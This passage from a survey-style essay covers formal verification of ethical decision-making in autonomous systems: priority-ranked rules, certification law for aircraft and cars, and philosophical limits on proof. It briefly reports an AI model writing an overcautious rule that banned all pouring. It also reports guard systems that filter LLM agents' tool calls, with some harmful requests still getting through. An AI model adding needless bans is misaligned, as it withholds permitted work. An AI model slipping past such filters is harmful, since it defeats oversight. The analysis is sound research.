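These checkers can refuse an action, but they have no way to choose when every available action is bad. Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump of the University of Bremen propose one in *Formal Raising*. Designers list ethical properties, give each one a priority, and mark some as hard rules. For each priority level Π, V_Π(a) is the number of properties at that level that action a violates. The program compares two actions as follows:

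1. If only one of them violates a hard rule, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, the program goes down the levels from the highest priority until it finds one where V_Π differs. The action with fewer violations at that level wins.
3. If no level differs, the program reports a tie.

The second step works like the ordering in Ethan, which also counted violations from the most serious rank down. In the main example, an attacker asks an assistant where somebody is:

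| Property | Priority | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | Satisfied | Violated |

The actions differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie. The designers did not have to write a rule that allows lying to protect life, because the exception follows from the two priorities. The program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, and its explanation includes that violation.

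The result depends on which actions are on the list. Refusing to answer would violate neither property, provided that silence did not endanger the person, so it would rank above the other two actions. In an agent, a language model would normally draw up the list, as Ethan's planner does.

Reporting a tie is better than choosing arbitrarily. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a person could then decide, the designers could add a property, or the agent could choose on practical grounds such as speed. Reporting ties suits an assistant that has time to ask, but Winfield's robot, which had two "humans" heading for a hole, would still have needed a tie-breaker prepared in advance.

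Hard rules need more care than the published example suggests. In the sample list, non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life is not. Drechsler and Plump weigh discrimination only against a minor inconvenience, where the hard rule gives a sensible answer. But suppose a rescue robot can carry the children out of a burning building first, and its designers have classed any preference by age as discrimination. Under the first step, that plan ranks below one that carries people out in order of distance, even if a child dies as a result. Making protection of life a hard rule too would solve this problem. Both plans would then violate a hard rule, so the choice would depend on the priorities, which put life first.

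Formal Raising is a proposal, demonstrated with a small C program. The program receives scenarios in which each action is already labelled true or false for properties such as "deliberate lie" and "endangers human life". Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision may be inappropriate if the labels are wrong, for instance if manipulation is labelled as honest advice.

The name refers to a larger plan, so far only outlined, to use the comparisons in a language model's training from the start and turn conflicts and ties into new training examples. A model trained this way might well behave better, but it would have learned a tendency to do so, as the penalised reinforcement learners did, and only the explicit comparison could support a guarantee.

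### Rules that a model wrote

Drechsler and Plump also suggest that a language model could draft the properties from policy documents, with experts approving the result. Several systems already let a model write the rules, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's model o1 write rules for their household robot. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed about three in ten hazards. Elsewhere they give 95.56% as the share of hazards stopped, and the two descriptions cannot both be right. The model also misapplied individual guidelines. It turned "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, so the houseplants were not watered. For a self-driving car, it turned a speed limit for fog and rain into a limit for the fast lane only.

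RoboGuard's published formulas contain a subtler mistake. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, the model wrote

□(goto(doorway) ⇒ ◇¬goto(doorway))

The model explained that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula requires it to leave only eventually. A robot that stood there for an hour and then left would satisfy the formula. The researchers' instructions to the model had recommended this pattern. A syntax checker would not detect the mismatch, because the formula is well formed.

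One response is to treat the rules as only probably right. In Chen, Kang and Li's *ShieldAgent* (2025), a model extracts temporal-logic rules from laws and company policies, and the system then learns a weight θ for each rule. The probability it assigns to a situation is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the rules that the situation obeys)

Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer's records without a manager's approval, which breaks a rule of weight 2. The customer has asked for the deletion, and ignoring the request would break a rule of weight 3. The system gives deletion a probability of e³/(e² + e³), or about 0.73, and not deleting a probability of 0.27. It allows an action if its probability exceeds that of not acting by at least a margin the user sets. With a margin of zero, it allows the deletion.

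Chen and colleagues introduced the weights because enforcing every extracted rule absolutely would block too many harmless actions. They report that the system identifies 90.1% of violated rules, with false alarms in 4.8% of cases, and takes 58.2% less time than earlier methods. The system is a useful filter, but a rule written in logic provides no guarantee if other rules can outweigh it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter system, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and guarantees that the call complies with the policy. The policy itself can still be wrong, though, and people also make mistakes when they write rules by hand. In Formal Raising, the sample rule for emergencies should require help within two steps, but its operator, next_a, requires help at both steps.

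Rules therefore need validation whether a person or a model writes them, and models make validation harder mainly by producing more rules than people will read. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explores an automatic check in which a model writes the same requirement in two formal languages and software compares the two versions. This should catch mistakes that occur in only one version, but it is less likely to help when the model misinterprets the original requirement, because both versions may then contain the same error.

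*Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before any tool runs, using rules that a model drafts and people validate by hand. The system had no violations with any of the models tested, and its task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative. Its proofs assume that each tool works as described, so a tool that reports "door closed" when the door is ajar would undermine them.

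The value of a guarantee depends largely on whether anybody has read the rule. A person can read AgentSpec's 12 household rules, or VeriGuard's function and its list of statements, once before the agent starts work. Miculicich and colleagues say that the soundness of VeriGuard's verification depends on the user doing this. RoboGuard writes new formulas as its map changes, and nobody reads them in time. Its theorem is true, but the 2% of harmful requests that still got through is a better guide to its safety. The theorem implies that those failures came from wrong or missing formulas.

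Generated rules still have a place, because nobody could write formulas in advance for every room a robot might enter. RoboGuard's way of combining formulas suggests how to use them safely:

φ = φ_approved ∧ φ_generated

People would write and check the first part, and a model would write the second at run time. Any plan that satisfies φ also satisfies φ_approved, whatever the model wrote. A bad generated formula could make the robot refuse too much, or fail to cover a hazard that the approved rules also omit, but it could not cancel an approved rule. The resident's bedroom rule would belong in the approved part. Like the smart home's residents, she could check it by reviewing a list of situations, including what happens when she asks for her glasses.

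## What regulators accept as evidence

An aircraft or a driverless car needs official approval, called certification, so somebody other than its makers has to judge the evidence. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes certification as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that an independent body has found that the system complies with the regulations. The law then treats the system as safe enough, but the certificate does not guarantee that it is safe.

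A proof can help most where testing is impractical. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours of test flights without a catastrophic failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft meets the usual limit of one such failure per billion flying hours. That would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years. Model checking can cover every sequence of inputs to a decision-making program in a few hours, though only under the proof's assumptions.

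### The pilot's judgement becomes part of the product

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that when an aircraft has no pilot on board, the tasks that regulations assume a pilot will do also need certification. British guidance at the time required an uncrewed aircraft to be at least as safe as a crewed one and to behave equivalently.

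It is hard to check that an autonomous system performs equivalently to a human pilot, because nobody has written down everything a competent pilot does. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) suggest starting from the human licence. Regulators would list the qualities examiners assess and work out how to assess the same qualities in software. Some of the examiners' methods don't transfer, such as written exams, because a program can store every answer without being able to apply any of them.

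Examiners also don't test for qualities they assume every adult candidate has. A pilot wants to survive the flight, knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and can tell that an unfamiliar noise is a bad sign. For software, somebody has to write these down as requirements.

One quality on the list is "ethical normalisation", which means understanding which rules matter more than others. Suppose a drone is about to crash, and the nearest empty ground lies behind a geofence, an electronic boundary it must not cross. The operator should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary, because otherwise the drone would come down among people. For an autonomous drone, Fisher and his co-authors suggest verifying the priorities, if the program states them explicitly, or testing the drone in scenarios built around such choices. This is the part of the framework where proofs like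 those about the Ethan aircraft could most clearly be used.

### One aircraft, three kinds of evidence

Webster and colleagues tried a method for producing such evidence on a simulated aircraft. A BDI agent called the Executive made the aircraft's decisions. It was a larger agent related to the one that the Liverpool group had checked against the Rules of the Air in 2011. The researchers interviewed aviation experts, checked the agent with AJPF and flew the aircraft in a flight simulator, and each of the three revealed something that the others could not.

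The experts supplied requirements that are not in any rulebook, such as checking the fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching to land. The researchers also had to state requirements too obvious for a pilot's manual, for example that the commander should stop trying to complete a mission once it is complete.

AJPF found a bug that the simulated flights had missed. One property required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. The agent took a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted it at only two of them, so it could hold two different readings at once and approve a route based on the wrong one. This never caused trouble in the simulator because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. AJPF reported the violation in under six minutes. After the repair, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm that the property held.

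The simulator, in turn, exposed an error in the model behind one of the proofs. To check the rule about staying 500 feet from other aircraft, the researchers gave AJPF a simple model with positions, headings and speeds. When another aircraft approached head-on, the model's closest distance was 1,129 feet, but the simulator's was 820. The modelled aircraft changed direction instantly, whereas the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees a second. Adding the turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet.

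All of these distances satisfy the 500-foot rule, so the error did no harm. If the rule had required 1,000 feet, the original model would have passed an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator. The revised model would still have this problem with a 900-foot limit.

The 500-foot result also covers much less than the word "proof" suggests, because AJPF tried 1,001 sensor ranges, one metre apart, but always with the same intruder on the same path. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a model with only an on/off alert lets the checker try both states at every moment, while a more realistic model may never bring the agent into some situations.

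A certifier would also question how the researchers formalized the pilot's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. Their formula requires an agent that believes there is an intruder to eventually believe that it is in its emergency avoidance phase. They argue that this is enough because the agent can do nothing else to avoid a collision. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would satisfy the formula. The researchers also assume that the sensors, route planner and flight controls work properly, which needs separate evidence.

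Before a regulator could accept AJPF's results, AJPF would also have to pass tool qualification, a rigorous analysis of whether software that produces evidence is reliable.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers, which call for different kinds of evidence:

| Layer | What it does | Example in aviation | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
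| Reactions | Adjusts continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Control theory, simulation, flight tests |
| Rules | Follows written requirements in normal operation | Rules of the Air | Model checking against formulas |
| Principles | Decides by priorities when the rules give no answer or may need breaking | Airmanship | Proof that the reasoning follows its priorities, plus checks of agreed scenarios |

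Ethical reasoning belongs in the principles layer. In an Ethan aircraft, that layer is the ranking of ethical concerns, and the ordinary plans make up the rules layer. Lower layers also reflect many ethical decisions. For example, a car that waits behind a stopped school bus is following a rule, and legislators did the ethical thinking when they wrote it.

The framework helps a certifier decide what to ask for, but it depends on the system detecting when it should leave the rules layer. The Cruise robotaxi had a rule for side impacts and followed it, so a principles layer above that rule might never have been used. Ethan has a similar weakness, because its agent uses its ranking only when it has no ordinary plans left. Evidence about the principles layer is therefore of little use without evidence that the system switches to that layer when it should.

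Regulators usually write for people and leave much unsaid, so Fisher and colleagues also want them to be more explicit. An automated air traffic control system could avoid conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all, so regulators should state how much traffic the system has to handle as well as what must never happen. They should also say which rules take priority and what counts as an acceptable reason to break one.

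Certifiers sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. A car may speed because it has misread the limit or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and the second may not be a fault. A BDI agent's stored beliefs would show which reason applied.

### What the current rules credit

The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Formal proof | Ethics |
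|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333, for aircraft software | In use, published in 2011 | Can replace some tests | Not covered |
| EASA's AI proposals, for aviation | Draft | Not required | Bias, manipulation, social acceptability |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Not required, but can support a safety case | Framed as safety |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, safety principles in draft | Not required | Framed as safety |
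| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | Published in 2014 | Not required | Framed as safety |
| BS 8611, for robots generally | Published in 2016 | Not required | Its main subject |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force since 2021 | Not required | Human life comes first |

DO-178C is the main route to approval for software in civil aircraft. Its supplement DO-333 lets manufacturers submit formal analysis in place of some tests, provided they justify the method and its assumptions. Airbus, for example, has replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also recommends formal methods for all but its lowest safety level.

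DO-178C requires the manufacturer to show that software meets its requirements, so a proof that an agent follows its ethical ranking could count as part of the evidence. The ranking itself would be one of those requirements, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to approve it. The evidence must also apply to the code that runs in flight. A manufacturer that used AJPF would therefore have to show that the agent behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

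The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications address AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), and cover data-driven systems.

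The aircraft in the published proofs make decisions without a human, using hand-written rules. A real aircraft of this kind would fall under EASA's Level 3, "advanced automation", which involves little or no human intervention in real time. EASA named logic-based AI only as one of the emerging technologies it planned to discuss at a meeting in September 2026. Verification of BDI agents therefore falls mostly outside the area covered by the agency's most detailed proposals.

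EASA also means something different by "ethics". The objectives in its presentation on the subject include avoiding unfair bias, not encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating users, and having no socially unacceptable characteristics. These are reasonable requirements for a cockpit assistant, but they don't help an aircraft without brakes choose between hitting runway lights and hitting a member of staff.

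For cars, the most important new rules come from the UN. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as a regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to test their systems virtually, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor them after deployment. They must also document a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe.

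A safety case gives a proof a natural place, because it breaks a claim into parts that need different evidence. For the school bus rule it might run like this:

- Claim: the car waits behind a stopped school bus until it may pass.
- Whenever the car believes that a stopped school bus is ahead, it decides to wait. Evidence: a proof.
- The car recognises stopped school buses quickly and reliably. Evidence: track and road tests.
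- When the car decides to wait, it stays where it is. Evidence: brake and control tests.

The proof covers one line out of three, and an assessor can see at once which lines it leaves to testing.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials will use the principles to decide whether a vehicle may use public roads, according to the government's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026). There are ten principles, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS expects the full system to be running in the second half of 2027.

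The draft principles include explainability, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). This might favour systems whose decisions follow from stated beliefs and plans. However, Farrell and colleagues point out that researchers still have no universally accepted definition of explainability, so it is hard to know what would count as evidence of it.

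For care robots, separate documents cover safety and ethics. ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for mobile servant robots, a category that would include the Care-O-bot. BS 8611 is a British guide to identifying and reducing the risk of ethical harms from robots. A proof cannot easily show that a robot complies with such a guide, because it contains no precise requirement to prove. Fisher and colleagues make this point about a recommendation from the engineering association IEEE that autonomous systems should have "a high level of transparency", which they see no way of certifying a system against.

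### Germany's priority for human life

Since 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harm but can choose what to harm, the system must consider the importance of each interest at stake and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

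The rule about life translates easily into a ranking. Write life(p) for "plan p endangers a human life" and p ≻ q for "p ranks above q". Then

¬life(p) ∧ life(q) ⇒ p ≻ q

A plan that endangers nobody's life beats any plan that does, however much property it destroys. This is the top level of an Ethan policy, and a model checker could test it in the same way. For every available plan q, the property would be

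□((B selected(p) ∧ B life(p)) ⇒ B life(q))

The car selects a plan that endangers life only if it believes that every other plan does too.

The ban on personal characteristics has a different form. Let p′ and q′ be the same plans as p and q, except that the people at risk differ in age, sex or some other personal characteristic. The ban then requires

p ≻ q ⇔ p′ ≻ q′

The ranking must stay the same when only the people's characteristics change. This requirement compares two situations, so no □ formula about a single execution can express it. Designers can meet it by never giving the decision-making program information about personal characteristics, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the list of beliefs the program may hold.

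That solution has two drawbacks. The car may still treat people unequally if its cameras recognise children less reliably than adults. Age also helps prevent accidents, because a sensible driver slows down near children. The ban applies only once danger to life is unavoidable, so designers could let the car use age before then, provided the part of the program that handles unavoidable accidents has no access to it.

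The law settles some choices and leaves many open:

| The car must endanger | What the law settles |
|---|---|
| A parked car or a pedestrian's life | Spare the pedestrian |
| A child's life or an adult's, at equal risk | Age may not count, and the car needs another way to choose |
| One pedestrian's life or three | Open |
| A passenger's life or a pedestrian's | Open |
| A 1% risk of killing one person or the certainty of breaking another's leg | Open |
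| A dog or an expensive shop window | Weigh their importance, but the law gives no order |

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving addressed the third row in 2017, when it held that programming cars to reduce the number of people injured could be justifiable, but the statute neither requires nor forbids such programming. The fifth row raises Ethan's problem with remote risks, because if any risk to life outranks every injury, the car must break the leg.

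If the child and the adult rank equally, the car needs a tie-breaker, as Winfield's robot did. A neutral rule, such as staying in lane and braking, would break the tie without considering anyone's characteristics. Designers could add this rule to the ranking and prove that the car always selects some plan.

The same section limits how far a car may depart from the rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it remotely. For a broken-down van beside a solid line, this gives roughly

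□(A crossSolidLine ⇒ B approved)

The car crosses the line only if it believes that the supervisor has approved. This rule is easy to verify because a person makes the decision that Fisher and colleagues would assign to the principles layer. It works much better when a van is blocking the road than in an emergency that leaves half a second to act.

### What holds up adoption

No product is known to have been certified on the basis of a proof about its ethical choices. A 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, compares the evidence for 11 autonomous systems, including a fire-fighting drone and the Care-O-bot. The evidence includes proofs, simulations, monitors and physical experiments, but no certificates. Only one of the 11, a research programme on automated driving, lists morality among the properties it analyses, and how to apply its abstract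 analysis to vehicles on the road remains an open problem.

Part of the explanation is a standoff that Webster and colleagues described in 2014. Manufacturers wanted to see regulations before they invested in autonomous aircraft, while regulators were reluctant to write them before such aircraft were in routine use. The UN rules have largely ended the standoff for cars, but it continues for aircraft that make their own decisions.

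The workshop report also describes obstacles within the field. Some techniques are well known in universities but not yet in regular use. Researchers in formal methods often lack industrial-scale cases, while those who build software agents tend not to know what formal methods can do. In a case study on catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements, some requirements that the robot seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware, a problem similar to the turn rate in the aircraft model.

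Some industries add their own demands. DAISY, which helps assess emergency patients, still needs evaluation with real patients and acceptance by regulators. Operators of nuclear sites make little use of AI because its safety is hard to demonstrate. A proposed design for a nuclear inspection robot has a safety system that runs alongside the control system and is physically separate from it. This may be easier to certify than a proof about all of the robot's decision-making, because assessors can examine a small safety system without understanding everything it supervises.

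Certification also assumes that the system and its surroundings will stay much the same. Assessors usually work from a finite list of hazards drawn up in advance, which can become invalid when a robot learns or moves to a new building. Fisher, Collins and their co-authors propose that a certified machine should carry two descriptions: one of how its parts should behave, and one of the limits within which the regulator approved it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the machine can identify the sensor as faulty, alert its operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but sends wrong data is harder to catch. The machine would need a description of plausible data, and the premises of its proofs would be a good starting point.

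## Whether a verified machine is an ethically adequate one

An assessor could accept every proof in a manufacturer's safety case and still think that the machine behaves badly. The argument that verification does not establish ethical adequacy has four steps:

1. A proof establishes that a machine's program, or a model of it, satisfies a specification in every situation that the environment model allows.
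2. People can rely on the machine to behave acceptably only if the specification requires acceptable behaviour and the environment model fits the world.
3. The proof takes both of these for granted.
4. A machine can therefore pass verification and behave unacceptably.

The argument is hard to fault. The smart home that left people in a fire at night followed its ethical theory correctly, and the Cruise robotaxi misidentified its collision, then carried out the manoeuvre intended for the kind it had identified.

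*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gives an extreme example. Suppose a robot has a component with two possible outputs, "I will choose a good action" and "I will choose a bad action". Its developers make the component always give the first output, and they easily prove that it does. The robot's stated intention is now provably good, but the rest of its software can do anything. No published system is this trivial, but the example suggests asking of any proof how much of the machine's behaviour the verified part controls.

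### Two agents with opposite policies

Suppose two driverless cars run the same program with different ethical policies. One ranks killing a person as worse than damaging property, and the other has the reverse ranking. Each car loses its brakes and can steer only into a pedestrian or into a parked van. An engineer checks both cars against the same property, which must hold for every available plan q:

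□((B selected(p) ∧ B violates(p, c)) ⇒ B violates(q, d)), for some concern d ranked at least as serious as c

As in the Ethan proofs, the selected plan may violate a concern only if every alternative violates one that is as bad or worse.

| | Life-first car | Property-first car |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into | The van | The pedestrian |
| May hit a person only if every other plan would | Hit a person | Hit a person or damage property |
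| Result of the check | Passes | Passes |

Both cars pass because "ranked" refers to each car's own policy. The engineer can tell them apart with a formula that mentions human life directly, such as one for Germany's rule that human life comes first. The property-first car fails this check. But the engineer had to supply the value judgement. Somebody who believed that property comes first would write a formula for that rule, and the life-first car would fail.

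Hardly anyone would defend the property-first car, so the test may look artificial. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe a dilemma in which both choices have defenders. A military drone is about to destroy a missile launcher that threatens a strategic factory. A missile is already on its way to a supply shed, where it will harm people. The drone can block the missile, which destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat, or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile hit. The researchers wrote three ethical theories in logic and applied each to the same facts:

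| Theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological (judges the type of act) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction, a bad effect, is the means of saving the people. Whether it permits destroying the launcher depends on a technical choice about how to compare sets of facts. Under one method, the harm to people is proportionate because the factory's safety outweighs it. Under the other, the harm is disproportionate because the drone's survival does not outweigh it. Engineers could prove that a utilitarian drone and a double-effect drone each follow their theory, even though the two drones would do opposite things.

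### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

Even a perfect specification would leave a gap between the program that the proof describes and the machine that runs it. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that this gap makes it impossible in principle to guarantee a program's performance by proof. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object, like a triangle. But a running program is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

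In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten verification researchers angrily accused Fetzer of attacking a position that nobody held, because their field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware. In a reply published with their letter, Fetzer said that his target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that people could, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Fetzer accepted "relative" verification, whose conclusions hold only if certain assumptions about the physical system are true.

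Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought program verification was in the same position as the rest of applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the physical world to the extent that the model fits it, and we usually judge the fit by experience. He warned against confusing a model with the thing it represents, but considered models of computers better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

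*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of specification for programs that act in the world, using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. One kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example by requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. People can prove from the program's text that it meets this specification. The other kind requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. Proving this would require a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

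The Liverpool group's formulas about belief are the kind that can be proved, so Fetzer's argument doesn't refute them, but it does limit what anyone may conclude from them about a real aircraft. The gap he stressed, between program and computer, is the least troubling one here. McCarthy remarked that we would be much better off if programs usually failed because of hardware faults. The gap between an environment model and a street full of people is far wider. Even if engineers closed both gaps completely, the property-first car would still hit the pedestrian.

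### Jilk's theorem

Jilk asks a different question: could software automatically check whether any agent, however designed, keeps to a code of conduct? He represents an agent as a program that acts, perceives the result, acts again, and so on. A history h is the sequence of everything that the agent has done and perceived so far. A code is a set G of good histories, and an agent P keeps the code if, for every history h in G and every perception x that might come next,

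h · P(h) · x ∈ G

An agent keeps an ethical code if its next action always keeps the history good, whatever it then perceives. The code is non-trivial if it counts some histories as good and others as bad. It is viable if an agent that has behaved well so far always has a way to continue doing so. The theorem is that, if a code is both non-trivial and viable, no procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it keeps the code.

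Jilk derives this from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. For example, the linen robot from the first section, given unlimited memory, could run another program, M, in the background, one step per cycle. It would stand still for people as before, but start driving at them if M ever finished, so it would keep its rule only if M ran forever. A procedure that could check every such robot could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

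The printed definition of "viable" is slightly too weak for the theorem. Compare it with what the proof needs:

| | Condition, for every history h in G |
|---|---|
| Printed | For every perception x, there is an action a such that h · a · x ∈ G |
| Needed | There is an action a such that, for every perception x, h · a · x ∈ G |

Suppose a code requires an agent to predict every coin toss correctly. Each toss has a correct prediction, so the theorem's condition as printed holds, but no agent is guaranteed to keep the code because it must predict before seeing the result. A checker for this code is easy to write, because it can always answer "no". The theorem holds for codes that some program can keep and some program can break, which includes any code worth enforcing.

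Agents with a finite number of states escape the theorem because they lack the memory to run an arbitrary M. A model checker can visit every state of the repaired linen robot and then stop. The code must also be simple enough. Formulas in temporal logic meet this condition because software can turn them into finite automata. Jilk notes that logic-based agents like those of Fisher and colleagues "presumably" avoid the problem because they have a finite number of states.

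Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to none of them. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 2 to the power of 100 billion possible states, which is too many for engineers to check exhaustively in practice.

The theorem rules out only a general procedure, and Jilk accepts that people can prove things about particular agents. He also describes a filter that lets an agent's proposed action through only if it conforms to the code, much like the checkers that researchers have since put between language models and their tools.

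His result matters most for agents that write programs. If the code forbids an agent to create another agent that breaks the code, the filter has to decide whether the new agent would break it, which no procedure can do. Designers could require every new agent to carry the same filter, but then each would need the same kinds of input and output as its creator, and the creator's filter would still have to recognise whether the new agent's copy was installed properly.

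### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Engineers can verify behaviour only against something written down, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can write down moral judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this argument against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
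2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

They rely partly on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code of rules is, applying it mechanically will eventually strike us as wrong in some case. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case, without general principles.

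A common reply rejects the first premise. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that a machine could infer principles from many sample cases, so nobody would have to list them. This might answer the objection to machine judgement, but it does little for verification, because nobody could then read the principles and check them. The designers' values would also still influence the machine. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) observes that designers choose which features of each case the machine learns from. If designers record the consequences of actions and leave out motives, they have already chosen much of the moral theory.

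The other reply is that a machine without moral judgement may still behave better than a person who has it. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound judgement chooses a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because of slowness and factual mistakes, while a machine does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser partly concede this but answer that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right moral reasons, which a machine cannot do. This requirement is less compelling outside war, where, for example, someone walking in a field needs the aircraft to miss her regardless of why it does so.

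Neither reply refutes McDowell's point, and the aviation rules support it, since every attempt to formalise "unless necessary in the interests of safety" failed. But his point shows only that a fixed set of rules will sometimes give a wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, how bad the result is and whether the machine can stop and ask. A linen robot that meets a strange case can wait for a nurse, but an aircraft running out of fuel can't wait for help.

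### Whose answer is the standard

People disagree about moral dilemmas, so there may be no right answer for a specification to require. Charisi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a set of principles for a machine means settling old philosophical disputes ad hoc.

Disagreement about dilemmas does not extend to every option. In the drone example, thoughtful people can defend blocking the missile or destroying the launcher, but nobody would defend flying away and losing both the people and the factory. Designers can therefore verify that the drone never does what every side rejects:

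□(B (canBlock ∨ canDestroy) ⇒ ¬selected(flyAway))

A machine that satisfies many properties of this sort has been shown to avoid behaviour that all sides condemn, but it may still choose an answer that half of them dislike.

For the contested choices, some public body can set the standard, as the German parliament did when it put human life first. Charisi and colleagues think that regulators could draw up general requirements with the help of experts, manufacturers could add stricter ones, and users could set personal preferences within them. This gives verifiers a formula to check and voters someone to hold accountable, but the standard can still be wrong, since legislatures have approved bad rules before. People who disagree with it may still accept it because they had a say in choosing it, and a society can't expect more agreement than that when it has to put one policy into a million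 cars.

### Concerns that nobody listed

People could agree on every ranking and still leave something off the list. Suppose a low-fuel aircraft has to choose between an empty public road and an empty war cemetery. Its policy contains nothing about graves, so the planner labels the cemetery an empty field and the aircraft lands there. The low-fuel check requires this choice, because it allows the aircraft to land on a road only if no empty field is available.

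A policy like Ethan's copes well with unforeseen situations because the agent can rank plans that its programmers never imagined, but it doesn't protect against concerns they failed to foresee. Bonnemains and colleagues accept that no set of facts can describe a situation exhaustively. They include only the facts that the agent's decision would change, and somebody has to decide which of those matter.

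Broader concerns leave fewer gaps but are harder to apply. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". If designers list the ways of killing, the list will be incomplete, and an agent that gains by killing will find a method that is not on it. If they instead forbid the agent from *causing* a death, they have to define "cause", including how much risk counts as causing one.

Designers can reduce the danger by having the planner label a field empty only if it recognises the ground as ordinary farmland or grass, and treat everything else as possibly important. The aircraft would then choose the road, because the planner would not have labelled the cemetery empty. However, the aircraft will sometimes avoid a good landing site because the planner doesn't recognise it.

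This objection also applies to people, since a pilot's training does not mention every kind of place that matters to somebody. But a pilot who sees rows of headstones knows what they are without a rule, so the reply that human codes are just as incomplete only partly answers the objection.

### Whether machines should reason about ethics at all

Some critics think it is a mistake to build machines with moral reasoning at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the usual reasons for doing so are weak. They say that people who want a robot that does not hurt anybody need a safe robot, and that calling it a moral agent only creates confusion about who is responsible. Cave and colleagues warn that machines built to be ethical could fail or end up in the wrong hands, that they could push aside the values of people whom the designers ignored, and that people who rely on them could lose the habit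 of making moral decisions.

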